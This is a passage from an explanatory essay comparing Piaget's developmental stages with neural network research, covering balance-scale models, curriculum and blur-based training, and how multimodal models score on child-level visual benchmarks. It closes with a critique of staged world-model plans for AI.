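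A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's response to a difference in distance depends on two weights in a row, *a* leading into a hidden unit and *b* leading out of it. The output is *ab*, the correct output is 1, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other:

a ← a + η(1 − ab)b

b ← b + η(1 − ab)a

If both weights start at 0.05 and η is 0.5, the output changes as follows.

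| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output *ab* | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Learning is slow while both weights are small, speeds up as they grow, and slows again when little error remains. Suppose the network's output must be above one-third for it to predict that a side will fall. Its prediction then changes between steps 6 and 7. A psychologist who saw only the predictions would see no progress for six steps and then a new rule.

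The calculation also shows how two learners can give the same answers but differ in their readiness to learn. The network still uses Rule 1 at both step 2 and step 6, but one more step changes its answer only at step 6. Similarly, Siegler found that among children who used Rule 1, eight-year-olds learned more from the same training than five-year-olds.

McClelland's network had two weaknesses as a model of children. McClelland had built in separate hidden units for discs and distances, and the network never settled on Rule 4. In 1994, Shultz and colleagues used cascade-correlation to train networks that did not need separate hidden units and usually reached Rule 4 by Siegler's test. Like children, these networks were also more accurate when the two sides differed greatly, which none of the four rules predicts.

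Rule 4 multiplies the number of discs by their distance, but a learner who adds the two instead will often give the same answers. The methods disagree when, for example, five discs on peg 1 on the left are set against two on peg 3 on the right. The products are 5 and 6, so the right side falls, but the sums are 6 and 5, so adding wrongly predicts the left. In 2007 Philip Quinlan and colleagues analysed cascade-correlation networks with a statistical method that groups similar patterns of answers, and found that the networks' patterns did not match the children's well. Shultz and Yoshio Takane disputed the method. The networks also learned only from examples, whereas many people who multiply learned the rule at school.

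These models make a sudden change in behaviour weaker evidence of a new mental structure, since McClelland's network kept the same structure throughout. They also suggest that abilities may appear in a fixed order because of the examples a learner sees. The networks relied on discs first because their training examples made discs more informative, so different examples would probably have produced a different order.

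### Whether learning in order helps

Abilities can appear in a fixed order even when no one arranges the training to produce it. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, from November 2026, reports a task in which people and small networks classified items, some of which followed a rule and some of which were exceptions. Each network received the same 240 trials as one of the human participants. When the trials followed no curriculum, both people and networks learned the rule first. The networks passed 60% accuracy on the rule after a median of 48 trials and on the exceptions after 144, and five of the 63 networks never passed 60% on the exceptions. In conditions where accuracy on the exceptions recovered later, accuracy on the rule fell somewhat, so later learning did not simply add to earlier learning.

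Training in stages might still make learning easier. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. Some sentences had clauses inside them, such as "boys who chase the dog run", where "run" has to agree with "boys" several words back. The network failed when it saw the full mixture from the start, but succeeded when Elman began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded with the full mixture if Elman began by erasing its memory every three or four words and gradually lengthened the interval. Elman suggested that children's limited memory might similarly help them learn language, by filtering out sentences too complicated to learn from.

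In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce the result and found no advantage in starting small. Their networks learned the full language from the beginning, and starting with simple sentences made the results worse as the language became more like English through restrictions on which nouns go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network failed because its starting weights were too small. As the calculation above shows, a network with tiny weights can spend a long time at the start learning almost nothing.

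Mark Lee and colleagues had a better reason for using an order in their 2007 robot method, because lifting restrictions one at a time means the robot doesn't have to search every posture at once. The method lifts the next restriction when the robot stops discovering anything new, much as cascade-correlation adds a unit when the error stops falling. But improvement under this method shows only that some restriction helps. To test whether the order matters, researchers would have to lift the same restrictions in a different order and give the robot the same amount of practice.

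Engineers rarely train networks on examples in a planned order. *Learning to Play* (2026), an overview of reinforcement learning in games, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of finding well-sorted examples. Programs that learn by playing against themselves avoid the problem because their opponent improves as they do.

### Learning to see through a blur

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over months and years. Blur could help a learner by removing misleading detail. Suppose one row of eight pixels alternates between dark and bright, and another is dark in the left half and bright in the right half. Replacing each group of four pixels with its average turns the first row a uniform grey but leaves the second unchanged.

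| | Original pixels | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Edge of an object | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Blurring a picture removes its texture but leaves its edges, so a network trained on blurred pictures has to recognise things by their overall shape, as people mostly do. Networks trained on sharp photographs tend to rely on texture instead.

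*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by changing the sharpness, contrast and colour of training images to follow human visual development from infancy to adulthood. The resulting networks relied on shape much more than networks usually do and performed better on distorted images. *Gradual sensory maturation promotes abstract representation learning* also reports that gradual sensory development makes networks depend less on superficial cues.

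Children who were born blind and later gained sight provide some evidence about people, because they missed the early period of blurry vision. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues report that these children have particular trouble generalising and combining information across a large area, and that simulated networks support the idea that missing the early blur can cause such difficulties. However, the children also went years without sight, so the missing blur is not the only way they differ from other children. The networks help because researchers can remove the blur without removing anything else.

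The order of ordinary visual experience may matter too. According to Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, head-mounted cameras show that what infants see changes slowly at first and faster as they get older, and networks that train on the videos in that order are later better at recognising things. By contrast, the Zero-shot World Model of Aw and colleagues did about as well on most tasks whether or not its video was in order of the child's age. The benefit therefore probably depends on the network and the task. None of these experiments tests Piaget's stages, because they change the senses or the data but not how the network learns.

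### Models that pass the advanced tests first

Multimodal language models, which process images as well as text, seem to reverse Piaget's order. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about 12 abilities, assigned each ability to one of Piaget's stages, and tested 230 models (*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*). The table averages the published scores within each stage and also lists two of the abilities separately.

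| | People | GPT-o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor (five abilities) | 83.8% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
| Concrete operational (four abilities) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 57.3% |
| Formal operational (three abilities) | 87.2% | 90.3% | 86.5% |
| Object permanence | 88.1% | 57.0% | 52.9% |
| Taking another's perspective | 92.0% | 55.2% | 43.1% |

Larger models were clearly better at the formal operational questions, but size helped much less with most of the others. Larger models were slightly worse at taking another person's perspective, which Piaget tested with his three mountains task.

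The reversal depends partly on how Li and colleagues sorted the abilities. They counted tool use and understanding intentions as formal operational. But Piaget described one-year-olds pulling things closer with sticks, and the experiments with sticky mittens suggest that infants notice people's goals even earlier. Moving these two abilities to the sensorimotor group raises GPT-o1's average there to 76.4%, compared with 84.7% for people. That leaves only reasoning about mechanisms in the formal group, where GPT-o1 scored 85.1% and people 87.7%. The models still do worse on the early abilities, but by much less.

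The questions are also harder than the infant tests they are based on. In one kind of object permanence question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then shuffles them. A model that loses track of the cup may still represent the ball as existing. A five-month-old would also fail this question.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have improved quickly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that depend little on language, such as tracing a line through a tangle or finding a matching shape. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was about 20% behind six-year-olds, and The Decoder reported that it was the only model to beat three-year-olds. By July, Kimi (2026) was reporting near-adult scores for models that could write and run Python code while they worked.

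| Test | Date in 2026 | Best model | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, without tools | January | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% | 94.1% |
| BabyVision, with Python | July | Claude Fable 5, 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | 93.1% |

The first two rows differ in both the models and the tools, so they do not show how much the models' own vision improved. Python lets a model enlarge or measure part of a picture. Chen and colleagues point out that people often draw on such puzzles to solve them, so using Python is not obviously cheating.

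The third test, from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is harder for models. It has 522 questions about things people can work out at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, compared with 88.9% on BabyVision with Python. Giving models tools narrowed the gap with people but did not close it. The test measures what adults infer from years of experience, so it does not show that current models lack what infants know.

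### Whether sensorimotor knowledge has to come first

The results are evidence against the claim that Piaget's order applies to every possible learner, which implies that a model that cannot keep track of a hidden ball should not be able to reason about machines. They are much weaker evidence about children, because the models learned from text and pictures made by people who had already been through infancy. For example, a language model can read that a sum does not depend on the order of counting, which the boy in Piaget's story about the pebbles discovers by counting.

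Piaget could also argue that a model may give an advanced answer without advanced reasoning. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Many models answered the original correctly and the altered version wrongly, which suggests that they relied on familiar patterns. Other models did badly on the originals.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that later abilities depend on earlier ones. Across the models, scores for permanence, continuity and space were only weakly related to scores for most later abilities. But scores for most of the 12 abilities did predict how well a model performed on other public tests. Neither result shows whether later abilities depend on earlier ones, since a model can be better at everything because it is larger or had better data. A more direct test would be to train two copies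 of a model, give only one extra experience with objects, and see whether that copy reasons better about other things.

### Piaget's stages as a plan for AI

Some researchers propose to build Piaget's order into AI. Del Ser, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *World Models in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a world model should develop in four stages:

1. Perception, in which it encodes basic input such as pixels.
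2. Representation, in which it turns the input into concepts, objects and relationships.
3. Reasoning, in which it infers how these are connected.
4. Generalisation, in which it applies what it has inferred to new situations.

They also name six areas of research that the plan requires, including causal inference, continual learning and human guidance. The plan gives a useful list of what a world model should eventually do, but it includes no learning algorithm, experiment or test for when a model is ready to move to the next stage.

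Del Ser and colleagues' four stages also differ from Piaget's. Their first stage begins with encoding input, while his is about action. They put generalisation last, but newborns already extend sucking from the breast to fingers and blankets. They also treat accommodation as retraining, in a separate phase from assimilation, whereas Piaget thought the two always occur together.

Del Ser and colleagues' diagnosis of current AI is also out of date. They wrote that most systems were good at recognising patterns but lacked structured reasoning, so the remaining work was in the later stages. Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 failures by recent models and attributed 53% to misreading what was visible, 41% to missing what the scene implied, and only 5% to faulty logic. On this test, at least, the models' main weaknesses were in the stages that Del Ser and colleagues thought AI had largely mastered.

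Lee and colleagues' robot method is much narrower than the plan, but unlike the plan, it specifies what the robot may do at each level and when the program should lift the next restriction. Other researchers can therefore test whether the sequence helps.
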